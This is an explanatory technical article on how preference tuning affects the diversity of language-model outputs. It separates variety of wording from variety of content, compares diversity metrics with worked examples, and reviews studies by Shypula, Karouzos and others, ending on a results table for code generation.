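# Why studies disagree on whether preference tuning narrows a language model's wording or its meaning

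## How tuning can narrow wording, content or both

Tuning a language model on preferences about its answers usually makes those answers less varied. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reported that this tuning reduces variety of form but preserves variety of content. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed another family of models through its training and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, writing that the collapse is "semantic, not lexical".

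The two claims can both be true. They rest on different models and different measures, and a model's outputs can become less varied in wording, content or both. For example, a model asked for ten story ideas may phrase ten different ideas in similar ways, or it may reword the same idea ten times.

### From base model to tuned model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. A base model has learnt only this, from a very large amount of text, so it continues a prompt rather than really answering it. In an example from Lambert's (2025) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, two models receive the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B,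 a tuned model, gives only Bush's name and dates in office.

Post-training, which covers everything after the base model, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT): developers supply example answers and the model learns to imitate them token by token. Preference tuning then works on whole answers and makes the preferred ones more likely. Three methods recur in the studies of diversity:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) samples answers from the model, scores them with a reward and raises the probability of the high scorers. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipped objective that keeps any one update from going too far.
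- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes. That comparison replaces the separate "critic" model that PPO normally needs.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) skips reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains the model straight on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, with an ordinary classification loss.

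The reward can come from a second model trained to predict human choices, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Lambert treats training on checkable rewards as a separate kind of post-training and describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style. Shypula and colleagues count PPO, GRPO and DPO models as preference-tuned. For reinforcement learning, Karouzos and colleagues examined a GRPO variant with checkable rewards. So "tuned" means somewhat different things in the two studies.

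It helps to compare one model at every stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues used the model family released in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which includes base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints.

### Sampling, temperature and sets of answers

Software builds a model's answer one token at a time, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Temperature, t, adjusts these probabilities before each draw. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that raises each probability to the power 1/t and then rescales the results to sum to one. At t = 1, the probabilities stay the same. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, t = 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and t = 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33.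 At t = 0, the software always picks the more likely token.

Raising the temperature mostly fails to restore the lost variety. Verine and colleagues point out that only a small part of the vocabulary is acceptable in most contexts, but a model gives every token some probability. A higher temperature therefore shifts probability onto tokens that break the sentence. In the simplified case they analyse, coverage of the target language commonly rises with temperature at first, then peaks and falls below its level at t = 1. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) used ten open models to simulate populations of people and found that changing the temperature was not enough to give the models a human-like variety of concepts.

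Temperature acts on tokens, so raising it spreads probability over both wording and content. Studies also use different temperatures. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the recommended setting for their base model is 1.0. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled at 1 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, where they used PPO for RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback).

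Kirk and colleagues also measured per-prompt and across-prompt diversity separately, drawing 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. For per-prompt diversity, they scored each set of 16 answers and averaged the 500 scores. For across-prompt diversity, they pooled one answer to each prompt and scored the pool. A model with a single fixed reply to each prompt, different for every prompt, would have no per-prompt diversity but could still look very varied across prompts. In *Conditional Vendi Score*, Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024) write the total variety of a model's outputs as H(X) = H(X|T) + I(X;T), where X is the output and T the prompt. H(X|T) is the variety that remains once the prompt is fixed, and I(X;T) is the variety that the prompts account for. The dispute about wording and content is mainly about H(X|T).

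### Splitting variety into content and wording

That remainder splits again. Fix one prompt, let Y be the text that the model produces, and let S be its meaning. The entropy of Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

which is the average of log₂(1/p(y)) over the texts that the model produces, in bits. Eight equally likely texts give 3 bits and thirty-two give 5. A model that always produces the same text has an entropy of 0, and uneven probabilities give less than even ones.

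We now assume that each text has exactly one meaning, which Sivan and Tsodyks (2024) call the "single meaning approximation" in *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*.

1. To produce a text, the model must land on its meaning and then on that phrasing of it: p(y) = p(s) × p(y|s). No other meaning contributes, because the text has only one.
2. Logarithms turn the product into a sum: log₂(1/p(y)) = log₂(1/p(s)) + log₂(1/p(y|s)).
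3. Averaging over all texts gives H(Y) = H(S) + H(Y|S).

H(S) measures the variety of content. H(Y|S) measures the variety of wording among outputs with the same meaning, averaged over meanings and weighted by how often the model produces each. Neither can be negative, so the variety of content never exceeds the total variety. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) states this inequality as a lemma.

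*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example with uneven probabilities. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.94 over texts and 0.33 over meanings. The difference of about 0.6 comes from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

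In a larger invented example, a prompt asks for something to do at the weekend. The base model suggests eight activities equally often and has four equally likely phrasings for each. That makes 32 equally likely texts, or 5 bits, of which 3 are content and 2 are wording. Tuned model A still suggests all eight activities equally often but has only one phrasing for each, so it has 3 bits, all content. Tuned model B also has 3 bits, but they are all wording, because it always suggests hiking and has eight equally likely ways to phrase it.

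Tuning has reduced the total entropy of both models from 5 bits to 3, and each now produces eight distinct texts. Neither total entropy nor a count of distinct texts can tell the models apart, though a user looking for weekend ideas would quickly notice the difference. Model B's variety of wording has risen from 2 bits to 3, while its variety of content has fallen to zero.

### Why the same training could do either

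*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best attainable result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(R/β), where R is its reward and β is the weight of the penalty. The odds between two answers are therefore multiplied by exp(reward gap/β). With β = 0.05, the value that Kirk and colleagues used, the odds of an answer over a rival that scores 0.1 lower increase by a factor of about 7.4.

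If the reward depends only on what an answer says, the formula multiplies the probability of every phrasing of a given meaning by the same factor. The relative odds of those phrasings stay the same, while probability moves from some meanings to others. If the reward depends only on style, and the mix of styles is the same for every meaning, each meaning keeps its total probability and only the phrasing narrows. So the formula doesn't settle whether tuning narrows wording or content, which depends on what the reward responds to. Lambert's remark about style suggests that wording would narrow, whereas a reward for the correct answer to a mathematics problem bears on content.

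The formula describes an optimum that a real training run may not reach. It also assumes a penalty that the reinforcement learning Karouzos and colleagues studied in Olmo 3 did not use. Finally, it only reweights texts that the starting model could already produce, so Model B could not get eight phrasings for hiking from a base model that can produce only four. The other four would need to have a tiny probability in the base model already or come from the example answers used in SFT.

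### Why common measures estimate neither part

Estimating the two parts is possible in principle. Sivan and Tsodyks did it for human speech, using 20 spoken narratives that the linguist William Labov had collected. Under a language model, the narratives carried about 40 bits of information per clause. The researchers then put a paraphrase of the whole story in front of the model, which fixes the meaning in advance, and measured what was left. About 20 bits remained, so roughly half of the information was wording and half was meaning. (The method is noisy: some clauses came out with negative information in their meaning, which cannot be right.)

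This measures how improbable people's clauses are under a model, not how varied the model's own answers are, but it gives a sense of scale. Counting sixteen sampled answers can show at most 4 bits of entropy, even if all of them differ, so this method can't measure the entropy of a paragraph.

Studies of tuning therefore use proxies, mostly counts of different n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words or tokens) and embedding distance (how far apart two texts are after a model converts each into a vector). In conference slides on their study, Kirk and Mediratta label the n-gram count "form diversity" and the embedding distance "topic or content diversity". The labels reasonably describe what each measure is meant to capture, but neither measure separates wording from content. Replacing hiking with pottery changes the words along with the idea, so an n-gram count also reflects content. *Visual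 Semantic Entropy* (2026) separates the average embedding distance into distance within groups of answers that mean the same and distance between such groups. The usual score adds the two together, so if rewording alone moves the vectors, the score is above zero even when every answer means the same.

The total is no guide to the parts either. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that fine-tuning nearly tripled the sensitivity of semantic diversity to per-token entropy. A given fall in entropy may therefore cost a tuned model more content, or less, than the same fall would cost a base model. (The semantic diversity in that result is itself an embedding distance, so some wording is mixed in.)

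Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed, comes closest to H(S). It groups sampled answers by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups, so someone has to decide when two answers mean the same thing.

### How finely to tell meanings apart

Whether a walk in the woods and a walk in the hills count as the same suggestion depends on how a study defines sameness of meaning. Kuhn and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each implies the other in the context of the question. They acknowledge that theories of meaning are contested, but argue that much of the difficulty can be set aside for a specific model and use. That seems reasonable for questions about capital cities, but much less so for stories or advice. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses a language model to judge similarity, with a definition written for each task. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic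 uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) also ties its measure to a specific use case.

The choice of how finely to sort the activities can change the conclusion. The numbers below give content and wording, in bits, for the same three weekend models at three levels of fineness. The coarse level only separates indoor activities from outdoor ones, with four of the eight in each group.

| What counts as one meaning | Base model | Model A | Model B |
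|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors or outdoors | 1 + 4 | 1 + 2 | 0 + 3 |
| The activity | 3 + 2 | 3 + 0 | 0 + 3 |
| Each text by itself | 5 + 0 | 3 + 0 | 3 + 0 |

The definition of meaning changes the split between content and wording, but not the totals. If texts are grouped by activity, model B has lost variety in content and gained variety in wording. If they are grouped by indoors or outdoors, it has lost one bit of each. If every text counts as its own meaning, models A and B are identical and their whole loss is in content. Two careful studies could therefore disagree about the same outputs only because they define meaning differently.

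Sorting answers into groups also discards information about how similar they are. Eight kinds of hike and eight unrelated hobbies both come to 3 bits if the judge puts each hike in its own group. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes that a graded measure, unlike hard clusters, can distinguish answers that are related but not equivalent.

### The possible patterns

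Once the fineness is settled, tuning can do four things to a model's answers to a prompt.

- Wording narrows and content holds, as in model A. The ideas are all still there in one house style, further samples go on turning up new ones, and a rewriting step could restore the variety of voice.
- Content narrows and wording holds or even widens, as in model B. The answers look different and amount to the same thing. Further samples bring paraphrases, and no rewriting will recover the missing ideas.
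- Both narrow. Samples come close to being copies of one another, and drawing more of them gains little of either kind.
- Neither narrows. A lower diversity score then has some other source, such as a change in the length of the answers or in the sampling settings.

Less varied content is not always a loss. If tuning stops the model in the Paris example from ever answering "London", its entropy over meanings drops from 0.33 to 0, but no useful answer is lost. The effect can also differ between tasks. If a model lost only variety in wording on programs and only variety in content on stories, an average over both tasks would show some loss of each and hide the difference.

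## How variety in wording and in meaning is measured

Telling these patterns apart requires at least two scores for each set of answers, one for wording and one for content. Researchers can choose from about a dozen measures. Two small sets of answers to the weekend prompt show how differently those measures behave.

| Set A | Set B |
|---|---|
| Go for a hike in the hills | You could go hiking |
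| Take a long walk up a mountain | You could go sailing |
| Try trekking some upland trails | You could go dancing |
| Spend the day rambling over high ground | You could go shopping |

Set A contains one idea in four phrasings, while Set B contains four ideas in nearly the same phrasing. In the terminology of *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026), Set A has high lexical diversity and low semantic diversity. A measure of lexical diversity should therefore score Set A above Set B, and a measure of semantic diversity should do the reverse.

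### Counting words and word sequences

Distinct-n is a simple ratio:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams in the set / total number of n-grams in the set

A score of 1 means that no n-gram occurs twice, and a score near 0 means that the same few keep recurring. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015) introduced the measure for dialogue systems, which at the time gave the same safe reply to almost any remark. On film subtitles, four stock phrases, including "I don't know", made up 32% of the standard system's replies.

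Distinct-2 is the number of different bigrams (n-grams of two words) in a set of answers divided by the total number of bigrams. "Go for a hike in the hills" gives six bigrams, which are "go for", "for a", "a hike", "hike in", "in the" and "the hills". Set A has 22 bigrams and none occurs twice, so its distinct-2 is 22/22, or 1. Set B has 12, but "You could" and "could go" occur in all four answers, so only six are different and its distinct-2 is 6/12, or 0.5.

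Even this ratio comes in two versions. The 2015 paper divided the number of different bigrams by the number of words, which gives 22/26 (0.85) for Set A and 6/16 (0.38) for Set B. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) divides by the number of n-grams, as in the calculation above. The choice of n matters more:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 23/26 = 0.88 | 7/16 = 0.44 |
| Distinct-2 | 22/22 = 1 | 6/12 = 0.5 |
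| Distinct-3 | 18/18 = 1 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Distinct-4 | 14/14 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |

With n = 4, each answer in Set B is a single n-gram, so all four n-grams are different and the two sets tie. Similarly, in real answers, which are longer, a three-word stock phrase lowers distinct-2 and distinct-3 but doesn't lower distinct-4 if the words around it differ each time.

Self-BLEU looks for overlap between answers. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures what share of a sentence's n-grams also occur in a set of reference sentences. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, turned it into a measure of diversity by scoring each output against all the others. *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024) writes the result as

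Self-BLEU = (1/N) Σ BLEU(sᵢ, all outputs except sᵢ),

where N is the number of outputs and sᵢ is the i-th of them. The scale runs the opposite way from distinct-n: a high self-BLEU means low diversity.

In Set B, three of the four words and two of the three bigrams in "You could go hiking" also occur in the other answers. BLEU-2 is the geometric mean of these two fractions, √(3/4 × 2/3), or about 0.71. The other three answers score the same, so self-BLEU-2 for the set is 0.71. In Set A no bigram recurs, so self-BLEU-2 is 0.

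The maximum n matters here too. Zhu and colleagues trained several text generators on image captions. With n-grams of up to two words, a plain likelihood-trained model scored 0.916 and TextGAN scored 0.942, so they looked about equally repetitive. With n-grams of up to five words, the scores were 0.408 and 0.746, so TextGAN looked much more repetitive.

Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) modifies distinct-n, which falls as texts get longer. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the denominator:

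EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

N is the number of different tokens in the outputs, C is the total number of tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. The denominator is the number of different tokens that C random draws would produce on average if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. An EAD near 1 therefore means the outputs repeat tokens no more than such draws would.

The correction has almost no effect on short texts. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the size Liu and colleagues used in their tests, and each word counted as one token, the denominator for the 26 words of Set A is 25.99, so EAD equals distinct-1 to three decimal places. For sixteen answers of 200 tokens each, or 3,200 tokens in total, the denominator is about 3,038, a correction of 5%.

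Liu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to rate the diversity of replies from ten dialogue methods. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.62 for EAD and 0.42 for distinct-1 on everyday conversations, and 0.65 for EAD and 0.62 for distinct-1 on film subtitles. These results support EAD only modestly, because they rank just ten methods and because a token-based score could correlate with people's ratings without separating wording from content.

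Liu and colleagues defined EAD on single tokens, but later studies compute it differently. Karouzos and colleagues, in their study of Olmo 3, pool all 16 answers to a prompt and average EAD over n-grams of one to five tokens. They cap the score at 1, because a set with no repeats would otherwise score slightly higher. They also keep V at the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary for every n. Since V² different bigrams are possible, this makes the denominator too small for longer n-grams. Shypula and colleagues use only n = 4, and they compute EAD on two outputs at a time before averaging over pairs. Any n-gram score tends to be higher for pairs than for a larger pool, where there are more chances for repeats. For example, two answers from Set B have a distinct-2 of 4/6, while all four have 6/12. EAD scores from the two later studies are therefore not comparable.

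### Comparing structure

A study can measure variety in sentence structure by using a tagger to label each word with its part of speech, then counting n-grams of the labels instead of the words. Every answer in Set B has the same pattern (pronoun, auxiliary, verb, verb), while each answer in Set A has a different one. For example, "Go for a hike in the hills" starts with a verb, a preposition and an article, and "Take a long walk up a mountain" starts with a verb, an article and an adjective. Distinct-2 over the labels is 10/22 (0.45) for Set A and 3/12 (0.25) for Set B. A high score means that parts of speech appear in many different orders across the outputs.

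A parser builds a tree that shows which words group into phrases and how those phrases fit together. A study can then count the different subtrees or measure how much two trees have in common.

Scores for grammatical correctness do not measure grammatical variety. Zhu and colleagues considered a score based on a context-free grammar (a set of rules for building sentences), which earlier work had used to evaluate generators. They found that it could not distinguish between models and tended to be higher for the more collapsed ones, which may have learnt only a few sentence patterns.

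Programming languages have exact grammars, so each program has an unambiguous abstract syntax tree, which shows its loops, conditions and assignments but leaves out spacing and comments. Shypula and colleagues first rename all identifiers in a standard way, so that calling a variable "total" instead of "sum" doesn't count as variety. For each pair of programs, they then divide the number of distinct subtrees of height 4 by the total number of subtrees of that height. Replacing a loop with recursion raises this ratio.

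Karouzos and colleagues cite that work for their own score but use a different formula, the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of subtrees that two programs share divided by the number in their union. They count subtrees of height up to 4 and compare only programs that pass the tests.

The two scales differ at the low end. Suppose both measures count the same subtrees in two programs, each with 20 subtrees and no repeats within it. If the programs are identical, the ratio of different subtrees to all subtrees is 20/40, or 0.5, and the Jaccard distance is 0. If they share no subtrees, both scores are 1. A ratio of 0.6 corresponds to a Jaccard distance of 0.33.

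### Distances between vectors

Embedding distance, the most common measure of meaning, never asks what an answer means. For K outputs to which the embedding model assigns the vectors e₁ to e_K, Karouzos and colleagues write the average distance as

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of outputs. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A score near 0 means that all the outputs lie in the same region of the embedding space, and a score near 1 means that they are highly dissimilar.

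Suppose an embedding model gives every pair in Set A a cosine of 0.9 and every pair in Set B a cosine of 0.4 (both numbers are invented). The scores are then 0.1 and 0.6, so the measure correctly ranks the sets by how varied their ideas are. Whether real embedding models do this reliably has to be tested.

The Vendi Score starts from the same similarities and turns them into a number of outputs. Friedman and Dieng took the idea from ecology, as *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) recounts. An ecologist who finds 99 beetles and one moth has two species, but for most purposes the sample behaves like little more than one. An effective number expresses this. *The Vendi Score* (2022) applies the idea to outputs in four steps:

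1. Put the similarities between all n outputs in a table with n rows and n columns. Each output has a similarity of 1 with itself.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the table. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for probabilities. If the outputs are all alike, one eigenvalue takes the whole total. If they have nothing in common, all the eigenvalues are equal.
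4. Take the entropy of the eigenvalues and exponentiate it: VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The Vendi Score is 1 if all outputs are identical and n if every output is completely unlike the rest. With the invented cosines, Set A has one eigenvalue of 0.925 and three of 0.025, which gives a score of 1.4. Set B has one of 0.55 and three of 0.15, which gives 3.3. These scores are the effective number of different answers in each set.

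The Vendi Score can differ between sets of answers that have the same average distance. If four answers form two pairs of exact duplicates, and the pairs have nothing in common, four of the six distances are 1 and two are 0, so the average is 0.67. Four answers that all lie at a distance of 0.67 from one another have the same average. But the Vendi Score is 2 for the duplicates and about 3.5 for the evenly spread answers, which are more useful to someone who wants ideas.

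However, errors in the embedding model affect both scores. Karouzos and colleagues compute both from the same cosines and point out that agreement between the scores is therefore expected and isn't independent confirmation.

### Entailment and content labels

NLI diversity asks about the logical relation between outputs. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier gives each of the three a probability. The similarity of outputs i and j is

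sᵢⱼ = P(entailment) − P(contradiction), averaged over both directions,

and the diversity of the set is 1 minus the average of sᵢⱼ over all pairs. If every output entails every other, the score is 0. If the outputs are logically unrelated, it is about 1, and if they contradict one another it can rise to 2.

The highest scores on this scale go to answers that contradict each other. "You could go hiking" and "You could go sailing" can both be good advice, so a classifier should call them neutral, and Set B should score about 1. Four completely different suggestions will score no higher. Set A should score closer to 0 if the classifier recognises the paraphrases. The measure therefore suits questions whose answers can conflict, such as political ones, better than requests for ideas.

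Developers train these classifiers on single sentences, so researchers compare longer answers sentence by sentence. In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues match sentences by position, comparing the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of another, and so on. Two answers that make the same points in a different order could then look unrelated. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), samples sentence pairs from the whole set instead. That paper tested how well preference tuning carries over to new kinds of text.

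A more direct approach is to give each answer a content label and compute the entropy of the labels, using each label's share of the answers as its probability. All four answers in Set A get the label "hiking", so the entropy is 0. Set B has four labels, each with a share of 1/4, so its entropy is 2 bits. A high value means the answers are spread evenly over many labels. This entropy estimates H(S), the variety of content, from a sample. Semantic entropy is the variant in which two answers share a label if each entails the other.

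Some tasks produce output that is already labeled. For one experiment in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) had the base and chat versions of Llama 2 invent 100 customers each, with a name, age, gender, nationality and personality type. The distributions of nationalities can be compared without an embedding model or a theory of meaning.

Entropy over labels ignores how similar the labels are. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that Hill numbers, the family of effective numbers that ecologists use, likewise ignore how similar species are, and that they also require knowing how common each species is. If every similarity is either 1 (same label) or 0 (different label), the Vendi Score equals the exponential of the label entropy, computed with natural logarithms. The score is then 1 for Set A and 4 for Set B.

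### Running programs and asking a judge

For programs, meaning has a definition that a computer can check. Shypula and colleagues run every program on a fixed series of test inputs t₁ to t_L and treat the list of results as the program's meaning:

S(g) = (g(t₁), g(t₂), …, g(t_L))

Two programs have the same meaning if they give the same result on every input. A slow sorting program and a fast one therefore count as having the same meaning, however different their code is.

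Most programming exercises have a single correct behaviour, so this would ordinarily leave nothing to measure. Shypula and colleagues rewrote 108 competition problems to remove the goal. One of their prompts only tells the model that the function will receive lists of four real numbers, and gives an example. The model decides what to compute. They drew 32 programs for each prompt and scored the set as

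(number of different meanings among valid programs) / (number of programs drawn).

Effective semantic diversity measures both validity and variety in what programs do. A program is valid if it runs on all the test inputs without an error and returns something each time. A score of 1 means that all 32 programs are valid and no two of them behave alike.

The method can miss a difference between two programs if they differ only on an input that the tests do not include. Shypula and colleagues accept this because the error can only lower the score. The definition also makes very fine distinctions, so a program that returns an average and one that returns it rounded to two decimals can count as two meanings, although most people would call them the same idea.

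They also use a pairwise version, because the share of different meanings depends on how many programs are in the set. This version averages the distance between programs over all pairs. The distance is 1 if two valid programs give different results, and 0 if they give the same results or if both programs are invalid. As printed, the formula also gives a distance of 1 to a pair in which one program works and the other crashes. If two of four programs crash and the other two behave identically, four of the six pairs count as different, for a score of 0.67, although the share of different meanings is only 1/4. This makes the pairwise score harder to interpret as a number of ideas when many programs fail.

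Stories have no test inputs, so Shypula and colleagues hand that job to a language model. It receives two stories and rates how far their concepts and themes overlap, and it also rates the quality of each story. With all ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance is

d = V(g) × V(g′) × (1 − Sim(g, g′)),

where V is quality and Sim is overlap. Two stories with a quality of 0.8 each and an overlap of 0.25 have a distance of 0.48. A high average means that the stories are both good and unlike each other. To limit the cost, the researchers had the judge rate only 32 randomly chosen pairs for each set of stories.

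A language model judge is more flexible than a formula because its instructions can specify which differences matter. Those instructions also set how finely the judge distinguishes meanings, so they partly determine the result. Shypula and colleagues studied programs partly to avoid this kind of dependence. They wanted at least one setting in which no language model evaluates another, and they noted that little research had examined how robust such judges of diversity are.

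### One measure under several names

The formulas for diversity measures are mostly clear, but the names for these measures are inconsistent. In January 2026, Karouzos and colleagues called EAD a measure of syntactic diversity in their paper on domain shift. In April, the same three researchers called it lexical in their Olmo 3 study, where an appendix also wrongly expands the abbreviation as "Expected Agreement Diversity". The January label follows Kirk and colleagues, who treated EAD as a measure of syntactic diversity, embedding distance as semantic and NLI diversity as logical. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes EAD as a measure of lexical richness.

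"Lexical" is a better name for what EAD measures than "syntactic". There is some basis for "syntactic" because longer n-grams reflect word order, but EAD does not analyze grammar. Replacing "walk" with "hike" can change the score even though the sentence's structure stays the same.

Embedding similarity, usually treated as a measure of meaning, has also been labeled a measure of wording. The 2024 paper on ORPO, a method that combines SFT and preference tuning in one step, reports the average cosine similarity between embeddings of a model's answers under the heading of lexical diversity. A reader who relied on that heading would mistake evidence about content for evidence about wording.

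Mohammadi uses "syntactic diversity" in yet another sense, to mean the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Mohammadi had Llama 2 continue a sentence about a startup's chief executive for up to 64 tokens, computed the entropy over the five most likely next tokens at each step, and averaged it over all steps. The average is high when the model spreads its probability over several tokens. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* calls this "token-level prediction diversity", distinguishes it from variety among finished outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

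Token entropy counts variation in wording and in meaning alike. Suppose a model gives the four answers in Set A equally often. The first word is "Go", "Take", "Try" or "Spend", which contributes 2 bits of entropy, and it determines the rest of the answer. If a model gives the answers in Set B equally often, only the last word varies, and it also contributes 2 bits. The totals are equal even though the variation is entirely in wording for Set A and entirely in content for Set B. Averaged over the words of each answer, the entropy is 0.31 bits for Set A and 0.5 for Set B, but only because the answers in Set B are shorter.

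The label "semantic" can be just as misleading. Mohammadi compared the meaning of 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was" using embeddings and the cosine similarity between TF-IDF vectors. A TF-IDF vector has one entry for each word in the collection, with more weight for words that occur in few texts. Two texts with no words in common, such as "Go for a hike in the hills" and "Try trekking some upland trails", have a similarity of 0, whatever they mean. Any two answers in Set B share three of their four words, so their similarity is 0.75 if every word has the same weight. TF-IDF similarity therefore behaves like distinct-n on the two sets, not like a measure of meaning.

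The same label can refer to different measures even within one paper. Shypula and colleagues report "neural" diversity for both programs and stories. For programs, they calculate it with CodeBERTScore, which compares code through embeddings. For stories, they use the judge's rating before any weighting by quality.

| Label | What the study measured | Who used the label |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | EAD | Shypula and colleagues; Karouzos and colleagues on Olmo 3 |
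| Lexical | Distinct-n | *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* |
| Lexical | Embedding similarity | The developers of ORPO |
| Syntactic | EAD | Kirk and colleagues; Karouzos and colleagues on domain shift |
| Syntactic | Entropy of next-token probabilities | Mohammadi |
| Syntactic | Subtrees of programs | Shypula and colleagues |
| Structural | Subtrees of programs | Karouzos and colleagues on Olmo 3 |
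| Form | Count of different n-grams | Kirk and Mediratta, in their slides |
| Semantic | Embedding distance | Kirk and colleagues; Karouzos and colleagues on Olmo 3 |
| Semantic | Overlap of TF-IDF word vectors | Mohammadi |
| Effective semantic | Results on test inputs, or a judge's rating weighted by quality | Shypula and colleagues |
| Topic or content | Embedding distance | Kirk and Mediratta, in their slides |
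| Neural | CodeBERTScore for programs, a judge's rating for stories | Shypula and colleagues |
| Logical | NLI diversity | Kirk and colleagues; Karouzos and colleagues on Olmo 3 |

Results can seem to confirm one another because they share a label. Kirk and colleagues and Mohammadi both report lower "syntactic" diversity in tuned models, but they measured different things, and neither measured sentence structure. Kirk and colleagues counted n-grams in finished summaries and found that PPO lowers diversity. Mohammadi measured how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token and found less spread in Llama 2's chat model than in its base model.

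## The view that wording narrows more than content

The best evidence that tuning narrows wording more than content comes from Shypula and colleagues. In their main experiment, preference-tuned models wrote programs that looked more alike than the base models' programs. Yet from the same number of attempts, the tuned models produced more working programs that did different things from one another. Their experiment with stories had very different results, which limits how widely the view applies.

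### Why they tested programs

Comparing the meaning of answers to the weekend prompt requires a judgment about whether hiking and trekking are the same idea, and most studies leave that judgment to an embedding model. For programs, researchers can run the code to check whether two answers do the same thing.

The choice turned out to matter. Shypula, Li and colleagues, in *Does Instruction Tuning Reduce Diversity?*, a workshop abstract of the same project, reported that neural measures of diversity correlate poorly with the measure based on running the code. In the full results, CodeBERTScore fell sharply from base to preference-tuned models while the execution-based measure rose. With embeddings alone, the researchers would probably have concluded that content had collapsed. (The two measures also treat broken programs differently. CodeBERTScore gives credit for variety among them and effective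 semantic diversity doesn't, so the disagreement can't all be blamed on the embeddings.)

### The tasks and the models

Shypula and colleagues selected their 108 open-ended tasks from more than 300 candidates in CodeNet, a collection of programming exercises released by IBM. Language models drafted versions of the tasks that state no goal, and the researchers checked the drafts by hand and corrected many. Each task has at least ten test inputs.

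Every model received each task in three forms. The first gave only the description, and the second added two worked examples, a function that squares a number and one that counts how many times a number can be halved before it drops below 1. The third used the same example tasks but asked the model to describe its function before writing it.

The main comparison covers 19 models built on Llama 2 or Llama 3.1, some small (7 or 8 billion parameters) and some large (70 billion). Meta tuned some of them, and the Allen Institute for AI tuned the rest under the name Tülu.

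| Group | Models | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Llama 2, Llama 3.1 | 4 |
| SFT | Tülu 2 SFT, Tülu 3 SFT | 4 |
| DPO | Tülu 2 DPO, Tülu 3 DPO, Llama 3.1 Instruct | 6 |
| RL (PPO or GRPO) | Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 3, Tülu 3.1 | 5 |

With 32 samples per task and prompt, the total is nearly 197,000 programs. Each model is grouped only by the most aggressive method in its training. A model that went through DPO and then PPO counts as RL, so a difference between SFT and RL models can include the effect of DPO.

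Each comparison gives the same prompt to two models of the same family and size that differ in their tuning. The researchers avoided pairing a Tülu model with one of Meta's tuned models, because the two developers' training differs in many other ways.

### What happened to the programs

Shypula and colleagues report their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.8 or more is a large effect. A positive number in the table below means the more heavily tuned group scored higher. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

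| Comparison | Share of valid programs | Effective semantic diversity | Syntactic diversity | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 1.37 | 1.36 | −0.34* | 0.21* |
| Base to DPO | 1.11 | 1.10 | −0.84 | −1.68 |
| Base to RL | 1.67 | 1.54 | −1.20 | −0.66 |
| Base to preference-tuned (DPO and RL) | 1.34 | 1.29 | −1.45 | −0.77 |
| SFT to DPO | 0.51* | 0.39* | −0.90 | −0.63 |
| SFT to RL | 3.19 | 2.49 | −2.43 | −1.20 |
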